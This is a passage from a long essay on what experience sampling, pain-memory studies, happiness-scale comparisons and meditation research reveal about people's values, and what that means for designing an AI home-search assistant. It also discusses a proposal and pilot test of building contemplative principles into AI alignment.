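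A defender of introspection could say that both groups described themselves correctly and that people's experiences differ. Schwitzgebel replies that human bodies and behaviour vary within limits, and that differences in experience this large should show up elsewhere, such as in tests of visual acuity. Perhaps people's experiences are alike until they introspect, and introspecting changes them. In that case, their reports reveal little about their experience when they are not introspecting, which is most of the time.

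Besides the exception he makes for serious pain, Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to go badly wrong about a bright red object straight ahead. Many of his other examples concern the structure of experience, such as how wide the clear area of vision is or whether joy has a location in the body. A home-search assistant needs only a report of whether the renter was irritated, and his evidence that people get this wrong is weaker. He says that his wife often notices he is angry about washing the dishes when he looks for anger and finds none, and that she is usually right. But someone could look angry without feeling angry, and he offers only his opinion that this doesn't explain every case.

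He also suspects that people have little idea of what makes them happy, for instance whether they really enjoy Christmas, or prefer a family meal out to weeding. This doubt matters more for the assistant, and experience sampling can partly test it. Researchers could compare what the renter says about her weekends with what she reported feeling when her phone prompted her during several of them. The comparison would reveal errors of memory, but not errors about her feelings at the time, because it relies on her own reports of them.

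### Desires that people try to resist

An hour's interview for every six moments limits a study to a few participants. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, asked for less detail from more people. Their participants were 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, about three-quarters of them students. They carried handheld devices that signaled them seven times a day for a week. At each signal, they said whether they were feeling a desire or had felt one in the past half hour. If so, they reported what the desire was for, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it, and how much it conflicted with their personal goals. They answered 92% of the signals and reported 7,827 desires.

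People had a current desire about half the time, most often to eat, sleep or drink. They reported that 47% of these desires conflicted to some degree with a goal, and rated about 20% as quite or highly conflicting. Stronger desires were no more likely to involve conflict than weaker ones. People tried to resist 42% of their desires, and acted on about 17% of those and 70% of the rest.

Those rates together imply that about 15% of the desires people acted on were ones they had tried to resist. A system that learned only from behaviour would count each of these as a preference, and would miss the roughly 35% of all desires that people resisted successfully. A general questionnaire can miss trade-offs instead, because someone can rate health as very important without revealing how often she gives it up, or for what.

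Conflict also depended on the type of desire. A companion paper, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, reports average conflict of 1.69 for sleep and 0.84 for eating, on a scale from 0 to 4. People resisted the desire to sleep 61% of the time and the desire to eat 44% of the time. But when a person keeps fighting off sleep, it is hard to tell whether the desire or the resistance reflects her values. She may be devoted to her work or afraid of losing her job. The researchers asked which goal was in conflict and how important it was, which helps, but an important goal may still be one that someone else imposed.

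Conflict also varied with setting, averaging 1.58 at work and 0.87 in other people's homes. Participants tried to resist a desire 28% of the time when people nearby were already doing the desired thing, compared with 38% otherwise. An interviewer who met the renter only at home would get incomplete evidence about the renter's conflicts.

Participants who scored high on a self-control questionnaire had weaker desires, experienced less conflict and tried to resist less often, and when they did try, they were no more successful than anyone else. Wenzel (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, cites this as evidence against the view that such people are unusually good at resisting desires. Hofmann and colleagues think these people arrange their lives to avoid temptation.

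If so, sampling can miss some of a person's strongest values. A renter who cares so much about quiet that she moved away from the main road years ago will rarely report being disturbed by noise, so her samples would look like those of someone who doesn't mind noise. The assistant would have to ask her what she has already arranged her life around.

Nobody observed what the study's participants did, and answering questions about desire 49 times in a week may have made them notice more desires. The resistance figures are correlations. People may choose to resist when they expect to succeed, so trying to resist is probably less effective than the drop from 70% to 17% suggests.

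### Moral events in ordinary days

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) used the method to study moral and immoral acts, a subject closer to values. They signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, people said whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour and, if so, described it in their own words. Of the 13,240 reports, 29% included such an act, and moral acts were slightly more common than immoral ones.

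The researchers then sorted the descriptions into categories. They used the five from the original version of moral foundations theory, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They also included liberty, which was proposed later, and two categories they added after reading the answers.

| What the event was about | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Care or harm | 50.6% |
| Fairness | 13.9% |
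| Honesty (added from the answers) | 12.8% |
| Authority | 5.6% |
| Sanctity | 5.2% |
| Loyalty | 4.8% |
| Self-discipline (added from the answers) | 3.8% |
| Liberty | 3.3% |

Honesty came third, although it was not one of the theory's original categories. A questionnaire based on the theory might never have asked about it, which is a good reason to let people describe events in their own words before anyone fixes a list of values for a system to follow.

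The percentages measure how often occasions arise, not how important each value is. Most people get more chances in a day to be kind than to be loyal under pressure, but someone might still end a friendship over one act of disloyalty. People may also leave out their own worst behaviour. They were more likely to report doing something moral than immoral, and more likely to report hearing about immoral acts than moral ones. Both patterns could reflect what people choose to report as well as what happens.

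Differences between groups were smaller than stereotypes suggest. Liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty somewhat more often than conservatives, who mentioned loyalty, authority and sanctity more often. Religious people reported doing moral and immoral things about as often as non-religious people, but they reported stronger guilt and embarrassment about their immoral acts and more pride and gratitude about their moral ones. Someone who judged values by emotional intensity would therefore find a difference between religious and non-religious people that does not appear in their reported conduct.

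In a follow-up study, *Moral punishment in everyday life*, Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues found that people wanted to punish a wrongdoer more when they were close to the victim, and less when they were close to the wrongdoer. Many of them would presumably have said on a survey that justice should be impartial. The samples can't show whether they believe this and fail to live up to it, or think on reflection that loyalty to friends is part of justice.

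The 2014 study also recorded how happy people were and whether life felt purposeful at that moment. Happiness varied most with whether people had just been treated well or badly, while sense of purpose varied most with whether they had done something moral or immoral themselves. A system built to raise users' momentary happiness might therefore arrange favours for them, while one built to raise their sense of purpose might help them do favours for others.

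### Pain as people feel it and as they remember it

Samples taken in the moment can also disagree with what the same person says later. The physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996). Patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy or a procedure to break up kidney stones, then afterwards rated the pain of the procedure as a whole. The later ratings reflected the pain at its worst moment and in the last few minutes. The procedure's length made little difference.

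Suppose two patients rate their pain out of ten at equal intervals. The first gives 2, 5 and 8, and her procedure ends. The second gives 2, 5, 8, 4 and 1. The second patient has suffered the same pain as the first and then more, for a total of 20 against 15. But the average of the worst and last ratings is 8 for the first patient and 4.5 for the second, so the second will probably remember the procedure as milder.

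Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this in a randomised trial, *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For half the patients, doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which added mild discomfort. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to return for another.

It isn't obvious whether a system should give priority to pain as a patient feels it or as she remembers it. She experiences every moment of a procedure, even if she later misremembers how long it lasted. But she lives with the memory for years and uses it to decide what to do next. In the trial, memory had medical consequences, since a patient who avoids her next colonoscopy may miss a cancer. Neither record seems to have authority over the other. A doctor could tell patients beforehand that a few extra minutes of discomfort tend to leave a better memory, and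 let them choose.

Developers of a home-search assistant face the same choice in deciding when to ask renters for a rating. If they ask at the end of a tenancy, a renter may give great weight to one awful party and a fight over the deposit, and forget 300 quiet evenings. If they ask every evening, they will learn about the quiet evenings but might not learn that she never felt the flat was hers.

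End-of-tenancy ratings would also be easy to game, since a landlord could neglect a flat for eleven months and be attentive only in the last. Evening ratings are harder to game this way, but a system that optimised for them might steer people away from anything effortful, such as raising a child or learning the violin. Whether pleasant moments are all that ultimately matters is a question for theories that make valence the basis of value. Most people would probably want a system to consider both records and ask them when the two conflict. Their answer may depend on how the question is put, because people in surveys sometimes say that one option would make them happier but that they would choose another.

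### How a new label can reverse a ranking

All these ratings are harder to use when a system compares people. In the desire study, for example, women reported more conflict than men, but their desires were less problematic according to 69 outsiders who rated each type of desire. People who felt entitled to special treatment reported less conflict, but outsiders rated their desires as slightly more problematic, though this difference just missed statistical significance. The groups may have held themselves to different standards, or felt the same conflict and chosen different numbers for it.

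Economists have long worried about comparing feelings across people. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, they came to define utility by preferences and largely gave up on measuring or comparing feelings until interest revived in the 1970s. The revived work depends on averaging people's ratings, which raises the problem of whether the same rating means the same thing for different people.

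Suppose a housing survey asks tenants whether they are unhappy, fairly happy or very happy with their homes, and scores the answers 1, 2 and 3. Three tenants in building A answer 1, 3 and 3. Three tenants in building B all answer 2.

| | Middle answer scored 2 | Middle answer scored 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for A (1, 3, 3) | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Average for B (all in the middle) | 2.00 | 2.80 |

With the usual scores, A is ahead. But the tenants only chose among ordered answers, so we can't tell whether "fairly happy" lies exactly halfway between "unhappy" and "very happy". If it scores above 2.33, say 2.8, B is ahead. That requires the step from unhappy to fairly happy to be more than twice the step from fairly to very happy, which seems plausible.

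The reversal is possible because A has more people at both ends. If A's tenants had answered 2, 3 and 3, no increasing set of scores would have put B ahead. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that even those answers would not show that A's tenants are happier on average, because each answer covers a range of happiness. One "very happy" tenant may be barely happy enough to give that answer, while another is ecstatic. To compare averages, researchers have to assume something about how happiness is distributed within and beyond the categories.

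A common assumption is that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with some average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Now stretch the scale by replacing each person's happiness $H$ with $e^{H}$. This keeps everybody in the same order, so it agrees with the answers just as well. The new average is

$$E\left[e^{H}\right]=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

The spread $\sigma$ now affects the average. Let group A have $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1.2$, and group B have $\mu=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$. B is happier on the original scale, but on the stretched scale A averages about 2.05 and B about 1.82, so A is happier. When the happier group also has the wider spread, a transformation that stretches the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking. Under this approach, the ranking is safe from reversal only when both groups have exactly the same spread, which almost never happens with large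 samples.

Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and found that none could be established without such assumptions. One of the nine concerned Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to richer neighbourhoods. Bond and Lang report that whether the programme made people happier depends on whether happiness has a normal distribution or a log-normal one, which is stretched to one side.

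Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups turn the same amount of happiness into the same answer, which economists call having a common reporting function. They report that the tests consistently rejected this. This problem is separate from stretching, because even if everyone agreed that the middle answer is halfway, the renter might answer "fairly happy" at a level of happiness her flatmate would call "very happy".

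The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that a reversal is possible. A developer also needs to know whether the scale that produces the reversal plausibly describes people. Setting the middle answer to 2.8 makes the first step nine times as large as the second, and someone could reasonably reject that spacing as unrealistic.

### Whether ratings predict what people do

One way to find out what people's ratings mean is to see what they do after giving them. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, did this with about 700,000 observations from surveys that follow randomly chosen people over time. The surveys covered 34 years in Germany, 25 in the United Kingdom and 20 in Australia (Oxford Sparks, *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*).

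The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave later. People who rated their health low were also more likely to visit a hospital later. Kaiser and Oswald found that the relationship was close to a straight line in all three countries studied, so each step down the scale went with a similar rise in the chance of leaving. They also found that a single rating predicted these actions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person.

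This is strong evidence that the numbers aren't arbitrary. It is also convenient for the renter's assistant, because moving out of a neighbourhood is one of the actions involved. If the renter rates her street 3 out of 10, it would be sensible for the assistant to start showing her flats in other neighbourhoods.

The straight line is weaker evidence that the steps represent equal amounts of feeling. Suppose the true feeling is $h$, a person reports $r=f(h)$, and her chance of leaving is $g(h)$. The surveys measure only how leaving relates to the report. That relation will be a straight line if $f$ and $g$ are both linear, or if they both curve in the same way. For instance, differences among the highest levels of contentment might have little effect on either the report or the chance of leaving. We can conclude that the scale is evenly spaced only if we assume that the chance of leaving rises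 evenly with unhappiness, which nobody has measured.

The pattern is also an average over many people, so it could hold even if the renter's 3 meant mild annoyance and her flatmate's 3 meant despair, as long as such differences roughly balanced out. Leaving also depends on money and opportunity. A poor tenant may stay on a street she hates, and a system that inferred satisfaction from who leaves would count her as satisfied. Oxford Sparks quotes Kaiser as saying that nobody knows whether the results hold in low- and middle-income countries, where many people may have nowhere else to go.

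### Asking everyone to rate the same thing

Daniel Benjamin and colleagues addressed differences between people more directly in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). They added calibration questions to a survey, asking everyone to rate something that should have the same answer for everybody. Any difference between two people's answers should come from how they use the scale. The researchers used these answers to adjust the same people's ratings of their own lives. They found that scale use differed substantially between people, that these differences were related to demographic characteristics, and that adjusting for them changed some standard results.

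Here is a simplified version for housing. The renter and her flatmate both hear two recordings, one of a quiet street and one of a busy one, and rate the noise out of ten. The renter gives 3 and 9, and the flatmate gives 2 and 5. Call the quiet recording 0 and the busy one 100 on a shared scale. If each person's ratings are a straight-line function of the noise, a rating $r$ converts like this:

$$s_{\text{renter}}=100\times\frac{r-3}{9-3},\qquad s_{\text{flatmate}}=100\times\frac{r-2}{5-2}$$

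Both now rate the noise at home as 5. On the shared scale, the renter's 5 becomes 33 and the flatmate's becomes 100. The assistant would conclude that the flatmate has the noisier room, although they gave the same answer.

The correction assumes that the two of them hear the recordings the same way. If the renter has more sensitive ears, traffic really is worse for her, and her higher ratings are accurate. Calibration would remove the effect of her sensitivity as if it were just a habit of choosing big numbers. That would be a serious mistake for an assistant trying to work out who needs the courtyard room more.

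Developers could avoid this by calibrating on something that doesn't matter to either person, such as how dark a grey square looks. They would then have to assume that someone who gives high numbers to grey squares also gives high numbers to noise and to the importance of quiet. Benjamin and colleagues separate a general tendency that shows up across many kinds of question from habits specific to one topic. Grey squares can only reveal the general tendency. The closer a calibration question comes to what people care about, the less safe it is to assume that they experience it alike.

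The straight-line assumption can also fail. A third recording, of medium loudness, would help check it, because a line can be fitted to any two points. This would test the spacing of the noise ratings, but not whether equal steps in noise are equal steps in distress.

Some decisions don't require comparing ratings across people. The assistant can tell whether the renter is happier in her new flat than in her old one by comparing her own ratings, provided that she hasn't changed how she uses the scale. Deciding which flatmate gets the courtyard room does require a comparison between people. The developers could ask each flatmate how much extra rent she would pay for the room, which replaces two private scales with pounds. But the flatmate with the higher salary can offer more for the same relief, so the developers would still need to know what a pound is worth to each flatmate.

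## Meditation as training for observing one's own mind

Hurlburt treats a participant's first day of reports as training and leaves it out of the data. Some meditators have spent more than 10,000 hours observing their own experience. If people can learn to observe themselves better, these meditators should have done so, and their reports might deserve more weight than other people's. Buddhist teachers also claim that practice lets people notice how a pleasant or unpleasant feeling turns into wanting something, a claim that bears directly on values.

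### How a feeling becomes a want

Early Buddhist texts describe a sequence that begins when a person comes into contact with something, such as a sound, and it strikes her as pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. This "feeling tone" (*vedanā* in Pali) is simpler than an emotion. Craving (*taṇhā*) comes next. She wants the pleasant thing to continue or the unpleasant thing to stop. Then she clings to what she wants, and begins to plan around it and justify it.

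Suppose a motorbike passes the renter's window. The noise is unpleasant, she wants it to stop, and she thinks, "I can't live here." This takes a second or two, and she probably notices only the thought. A trained observer would supposedly notice the unpleasantness as a separate event, and find that it doesn't have to lead to wanting the noise to stop.

Dunne, in *Mindful meta awareness*, discusses the difference between keeping track of one's own mind and explicitly noticing what is currently in it. People keep track of their minds all the time without being aware of it, as when the renter gets up and shuts the window while thinking about something else. Jonathan Schooler, who worked on the jam experiment, reserves the term "meta-awareness" for explicit noticing. In these terms, the Buddhist claim is that practice extends meta-awareness to events as brief as a feeling tone.

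Stated as psychology, the claim has three parts:

1. Feeling tone and wanting are separate events, so a person can have one without the other. Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction between liking and wanting.
2. Sustained practice makes people better at noticing the step between them.
3. Wanting tends to weaken when a person notices it arise.

This suggests that people may pursue many things because of cravings they haven't noticed, not because they consider those things important. If so, an assistant that learned from the listings the renter clicked after a noisy night would learn her cravings rather than her values, which are whatever still matters to her once the craving has faded.

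The hypothesis is less convincing for some desires than others. A father who sees his child in pain wants the pain to stop, and this desire seems to be part of caring about the child. If meditation practice made the desire fade, he would not obviously see his values more clearly.

### Whether meditators observe their bodies better

Researchers have mostly tested meditators on bodily events they can measure, because no instrument detects a craving as it arises. Khalsa, Rudrauf and colleagues (2008), in *Interoceptive awareness in experienced meditators*, asked people whether a series of tones coincided with their heartbeats. They compared Tibetan Buddhist and Kundalini meditators with non-meditators of similar age and body mass. According to a grant report from the Mind & Life Institute, the meditators had at least 15 years of formal practice, reported a strong daily practice, and had been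 on a retreat in the past year.

The meditators did no better than the non-meditators, but they rated their own performance higher and the task easier. This is a concern for anyone relying on trained observers, because an assistant that gave more weight to confident reports would favour meditators whether or not they were more accurate.

Perhaps a resting heartbeat is too faint to feel. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment that addressed this problem by giving people infusions of either saline or a drug similar to adrenaline, without telling them which. Participants turned a dial to show how strong their bodily sensations were, and researchers compared the dial readings with each person's heart rate. The 15 meditators again did no better than the 15 non-meditators.

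Heartbeats may also be the wrong thing to test. *Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence (S-ART)*, a review of how mindfulness works, suggests that meditation may train a kind of awareness that heartbeat timing does not measure well. Breathing seems a fairer test, since many meditators concentrate on it. *Follow your breath* (2013) reports that meditators had no overall advantage in detecting and comparing resistance to their breathing, though a later evidence review, *From Self-Esteem to Selflessness*, describes a group difference in telling resistances apart.

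Many of these studies are small. *Psychophysiology of duration estimation in experienced mindfulness meditators and matched controls* found no difference in heartbeat perception between 22 meditators and 22 controls. With groups of that size, a real difference of half a standard deviation would reach statistical significance only a little over a third of the time. *Preliminary evidence about the effects of meditation on interoceptive sensitivity* found no difference among three groups totaling 28 people. These results count against a large advantage for meditators, but a modest one could still exist.

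*From Self-Esteem to Selflessness*, a review, reports a study with a positive result. Two groups trained in meditation for nine months and a third for three, and they improved more at counting their heartbeats than a comparison group did. However, people can do well at this task by estimating their usual pulse, and the review describes the result as unrepresentative because meta-analyses have found no overall link between meditation and heartbeat detection.

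*Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity* also describes the heartbeat evidence as mostly negative, but it cites a study that comes closer to what an assistant would need. In that study, long-term meditators' ratings of their emotions during emotional films agreed more closely with their hearts' responses. The paper's own experiment, on faint touches, found that meditation expertise was associated with a difference in response bias, which is how readily someone says she felt something when she is unsure. A meditator might report more cravings only because she says yes more readily. Researchers can check for this bias in touch experiments by including trials without a touch, but they have no comparable way to guarantee a trial without a craving.

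### Ratings of twenty body regions

Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues (2012), in *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, got a much more favourable result. Their 38 participants had between one and 15,000 hours of meditation experience. They spent about half an hour moving their attention through the body, part by part, then rated how clear or intense the sensations had been in each of 20 regions.

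Fox and colleagues compared these ratings with a ranking of the regions by sensitivity to touch. The ranking came from earlier research on how far apart two touches must be before people feel them as two, and on how much of the brain's touch area serves each region. The average correlation between ratings and ranking was 0.44 for the nine most experienced meditators and −0.11 for the nine least experienced. Across all 38 people, accuracy correlated at 0.45 with the logarithm of hours practised, so experience accounted for about 20% of the variation in accuracy.

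The ranking is a questionable standard, though. It is based on data from other people (48 volunteers and 126 neurosurgery patients), so a meditator with an unusually sensitive back would score lower for reporting it accurately. Its two sources also disagree in places. The palm, for example, ranks ninth for sensitivity in the touch tests and eighteenth in the brain data.

Sensitivity to touch also differs from how much a person feels when nothing is touching her. The least experienced meditators gave their highest ratings to the back, abdomen and chest. After half an hour of sitting still, a beginner's back may well be the most vivid part of her body, yet the scoring would count her truthful report as an error.

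Experienced meditators might also have learned what to expect. Fox and colleagues write that in this practice the fingertips and face tend to produce clear sensations, while the back and legs feel duller. A student who had heard this from her teachers for years could rank these body parts roughly correctly without observing anything. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that people who persist with meditation may have been more accurate to begin with.

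### A randomised test of judgement about memory

Random assignment removes that last problem. Baird, Mrazek and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-Specific Enhancement of Metacognitive Ability Following Meditation Training*, assigned people to two weeks of meditation training or a different programme. Before and after, participants did memory and perception tasks and judged their own performance on each trial. Someone who judges her own performance well feels confident when she is right and doubtful when she is wrong, however many answers she gets right.

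Meditation training improved people's judgements about their memory but not about their perception. The comparison group did not improve at either. This is better evidence than the studies of long-term meditators because participants were randomly assigned to meditate, but it shows only a limited benefit.

Schmidt and Reyes (2019) compared two kinds of training and got a less encouraging result. People who practised attending to mental events became no better at judging their own performance, and people who practised attending to the body became worse. We can't yet conclude that meditation makes people better observers in general. It may help with some kinds of judgement, depending on what people are trained to attend to.

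None of these experiments tested whether people notice a want as it arises. Researchers could get closer by using influences they control. They could train a random half of their participants in meditation, then give everyone the tasks that Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues used to produce anchoring and other biases. If the trained participants' reports matched the actual influences more closely, that would be good evidence that practice helps people notice what influences them. The result would also be much more informative for the renter's assistant than a heartbeat test.

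### Whether practice reveals values or changes them

Suppose the renter meditates for a year and then says that quiet no longer matters much to her. She still finds traffic unpleasant, but she seldom wants it to stop. She may have discovered that quiet was only ever a craving. She may have valued it until practice changed her. Or she may have come to agree with her teacher that attachment to quiet is an obstacle. She could describe her present state with perfect accuracy in all three cases, so the assistant would not know which had happened even if she became a better observer.

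Laukkonen (2026), in *Clear Mind*, offers a theory that favours the first interpretation. He proposes that meditation strengthens useful signals in the brain and clears away noise. He splits the variation in a brain response $r$ into two parts, using a variable $z$ that stands for whatever the brain is supposed to track:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}_z\big(E[r\mid z]\big)+E_z\big(\operatorname{Var}(r\mid z)\big)$$

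The first term, the signal, is how much the average response differs between values of $z$. The second, the noise, is how much the response varies while $z$ stays the same. If $z$ is which of two pictures someone is looking at, a clear mind responds differently to the two pictures and consistently to each.

With values, it is hard to say what $z$ should be. Traffic may irritate the renter most on evenings when she has hardly seen her friends. The extra irritation is noise if $z$ is the loudness of the traffic, but it may be signal if $z$ is how well the flat suits the life she wants. Laukkonen grants that what counts as signal depends on the tradition, but he thinks there is a ground truth in how closely brain activity matches the world. A sound meter can supply that ground truth for the traffic's loudness, but nothing comparable records what the renter values.

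He also notes that some practices are explicitly "constructive", such as those that aim to generate loving-kindness. If the renter does one of these for a year and comes to care more about her neighbours, the practice probably produced that concern, as it was designed to, so the change is weak evidence that she cared about them all along.

### Meditators whose goals changed

The richest evidence that meditation can change what people pursue comes from Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *The varieties of contemplative experience*. They analysed interviews with 60 Western Buddhists from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions about difficult experiences connected with meditation. They also interviewed 32 teachers and clinicians. Most of the 60 practitioners taught meditation, and 43% had practised for more than 10,000 hours.

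The team sorted the experiences into 59 categories. These are some of the ones most relevant to values:

| Experience | Practitioners reporting it |
|---|---|
| Fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia | 82% |
| Change in motivation or goals | 78% |
| Positive emotion | 75% |
| Change in worldview | 48% |
| Delusional, irrational or paranormal beliefs | 47% |
| Change in empathy or closeness to others | 32% |
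| Loss of enjoyment or of the motivation to pursue goals | 18% |
| Flattened emotions or detachment | 17% |

Nearly three-quarters of the participants in Lindahl and colleagues' study had at least moderate impairment in some part of their lives, 17% reported suicidality, and 17% needed hospital treatment. These percentages do not apply to meditators in general, because the researchers looked for people who had run into difficulty and excluded four who reported none. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* cites two surveys with broader samples, which give some idea of how common difficulties are. In one, 25.4% of 342 meditators reported unwanted effects. In the other, 32% of 1,120 had felt disturbing fear, dread or terror during or just after meditating.

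A meditator who stops caring about promotion may have realised that she never wanted it, or her values may have changed, or she may have a symptom, having lost the capacity to want much at all. The interviews don't always show which of these happened, partly because people judged similar experiences very differently. For instance, some felt the boundary between themselves and the world dissolve, and their reactions ranged from curiosity to joy to terror.

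Lindahl and colleagues asked practitioners to describe experiences without using their tradition's technical terms, and coded the descriptions separately from the interpretations. Two coders agreed fairly well on the experiences (weighted kappa 0.70), but agreement was lower on interpretations and other influences (0.56). The team found it hard to separate the effects of a technique from those of the worldview and relationships that came with it. Of the practitioners, 97% said that a worldview or explanatory framework had influenced their experience, and just as many mentioned their relationship with a teacher.

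Buddhist traditions don't agree on how to interpret these experiences either. Some Tibetan lineages cultivate bliss and mental clarity as signs of progress, but teachers in other contexts dismiss the same states as hindrances. Theravāda texts warn that meditators tend to mistake blissful states for insight. So a developer could not settle whether the renter's new indifference to quiet was an insight by asking one experienced teacher, because a teacher from another lineage might disagree.

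Long practice also filters out some people. In a 1992 study that Lindahl and colleagues cite, 7.4% of meditators on an intensive retreat had effects bad enough to make them stop. People who dislike what a tradition teaches are also unlikely to stay for 15 years. If those who remain all say that compassion matters most, they agree partly because others have left.

### A design that could separate the explanations

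To find out whether meditation practice reveals values, researchers would need good records of participants from before they began. Participants could make 100 choices between homes, as in the attribute-weight experiments. For two weeks they could also report their desires, which ones they resisted, and what they regretted. They would also say what mattered most to them.

The researchers would then randomly assign participants to four groups. Two would learn the same meditation technique from teachers who emphasised different values, such as care for all beings in one group and duties to family in the other. A third would hear the talks about care for all beings without meditating, and a fourth would take an unrelated class. Some months later, interviewers who didn't know the participants' groups would ask them again what mattered to them, and participants would repeat the choices and daily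 reports.

| | Practice reveals values | Practice changes values | Teaching supplies the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between the new account and the old records | Better than the old account's fit | No better | No better |
| Fit between the new account and the new records | Good | Good | Possibly poor |
| Two groups with different teachers | Similar shifts | Similar shifts | Shifts towards what each teacher emphasised |
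| Group that heard talks only | Little shift | Little shift | Same shift as meditators with that teaching |

Suppose the renter says before meditation training that quiet matters most to her, and afterward that company does. If her old records show that she regretted living far from her sister and felt best on evenings with friends, the training probably revealed a value she already had. If they show that she was happy alone in a quiet room, the training more likely changed her values.

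The regrets and resisted desires are essential here because, according to the craving hypothesis, people's choices often go against their values. A participant's new account of their values could therefore be right and still fit their old choices badly. The researchers should also repeat the questions after participants have stopped practising for a while, since some changes may only be temporary effects of a retreat.

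Even a well-run study might leave some cases unresolved. A sociable person may be more likely to develop a new concern for company, and her old records would then seem to show a value she had not yet formed. She may also have had no settled view until she paid attention to the question. An assistant might only need to ask the renter before she meditates which changes in herself she would welcome, and afterwards whether she stands by the ones that occurred. If the two answers conflict, the assistant should at least not treat the later one as correct merely because it came after meditation.

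### Contemplative principles for AI systems

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose building Buddhist insights into AI systems directly instead of collecting reports from meditators. They think that external rules may fail once a system becomes more capable than the people who wrote them, and they want its good conduct to come from how it understands the world. They choose four principles:

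- mindfulness, which for an AI system means continuously monitoring its own processes and subgoals;
- emptiness, which means treating goals, beliefs and values as provisional and dependent on context;
- non-duality, which means not drawing a strict boundary between self and other;
- boundless care, which means concern for the flourishing of all beings without favouring any.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest three ways to put these into a system. Developers could design them into its architecture, write them into a "constitution" that the model uses to criticise and revise its answers, or reward reasoning that displays them. All three remain proposals, and the pilot experiment tested only whether adding contemplative instructions to a prompt makes a model's answers safer.

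The pilot tested only OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The researchers gave it 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests designed to elicit harmful answers, both unmodified and in six contemplative versions, including one that combined the principles. Another language model scored the answers against seven criteria. Most contemplative versions scored significantly better than the unmodified prompts, and the combined version did particularly well.

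The comparison leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. Equally long instructions to think carefully about who could get hurt, without Buddhist content, might have improved the model just as much. The scoring model might also have rewarded compassionate language, not just safer advice. A secular prompt of the same length and human raters would help rule out these explanations.

Even a large, well-controlled improvement would not show that the principles describe human values. AILuminate tests whether a model avoids harmful answers, and a hospital's code of conduct might also improve the model's score. Laukkonen and colleagues chose the principles because they think these reflect the nature of reality, not because of what people say they value. They call for comparisons with other traditions, including Stoicism, Sufism and Indigenous philosophies, and accept that the science of contemplative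 wisdom is at an early stage.

Boundless care in particular conflicts with the partiality that Husserl saw in a mother's love and that Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues found in people's wishes to punish. People might give up this partiality after enough reflection, but a benchmark score can't show that they would.

The difference could matter if the renter asks her assistant to tell her sister about a cheap courtyard flat before anyone else hears of it. An assistant built on boundless care might instead send the listing to whichever stranger needed it most. Both responses would probably pass a test for harmful answers, so the developers would still have to ask renters which one they wanted.

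## Matching reports to brain recordings

Brain recordings might one day show whether a meditator has noticed a craving. For now, researchers don't know what a craving looks like in a recording until people say when they had one, so they need the reports to interpret the data that are supposed to check the reports. Varela's neurophenomenology is a way of working with this dependence, in which descriptions of experience and brain measurements constrain each other.

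### Reciprocal constraints

Varela contrasted this approach with reasoning he thought too easy, in which scientists find brain activity that resembles an experience and conclude that it explains the experience. For instance, when each eye sees a different picture, people see one picture and then the other, and some neurons change their activity when the perceived picture changes. Varela objected that this finding doesn't explain how those neurons relate to the rest of the brain, or what makes their activity an experience.

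He wanted first-person reports and brain science to be able to challenge each other. If a scientist proposes that synchronised brain rhythms bind a moment of experience together, the proposal should also help make sense of how people describe duration. He exempted details too small to bear on experience, such as how neurotransmitters diffuse, from this requirement. He also complained that studies of emotion relied on what participants said without checking how well they could tell one emotion from another.

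Suppose the renter listens to scattered bangs during an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. She says that waiting for the next bang is worse than the bang itself. Because of this report, the researchers analyse the silences, which they had planned to use as a baseline, and find two patterns of activity. They ask her whether the silences differed. She thinks back and says that in some she was waiting, while in others she had started planning dinner, a distinction she hadn't made in her first report.

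The second half of this exchange is risky, because a person asked whether two silences differed may find a difference just because she was asked. The researchers should also ask her about pairs of silences with the same pattern, without telling her which pairs those are.

### Readiness for a hidden shape

A person's brain responds differently each time she sees the same thing, and scientists usually average these differences away. In *Guiding the study of brain dynamics by using first-person data*, Lutz, Lachaux and colleagues (2002) suspected that many of the differences came from the person's state of mind just before the stimulus, and that she could describe that state.

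Lutz and Thompson explain how the study worked:

1. Four participants practised the task many times and described each trial aloud. Some already knew how to turn their attention to their own experience. The experimenter prompted the others with open questions, such as what they had felt before and after the image appeared.
2. Together with the experimenters, the participants settled on their own categories for these experiences.
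3. In the recorded trials, each participant stared at a pattern of dots for seven seconds. A slightly different pattern then replaced it, from which a three-dimensional shape emerged as the eyes fused two images. She pressed a button once the shape was complete, then briefly reported her experience using the categories.
4. The researchers sorted the trials by category and analysed the EEG for each one separately.

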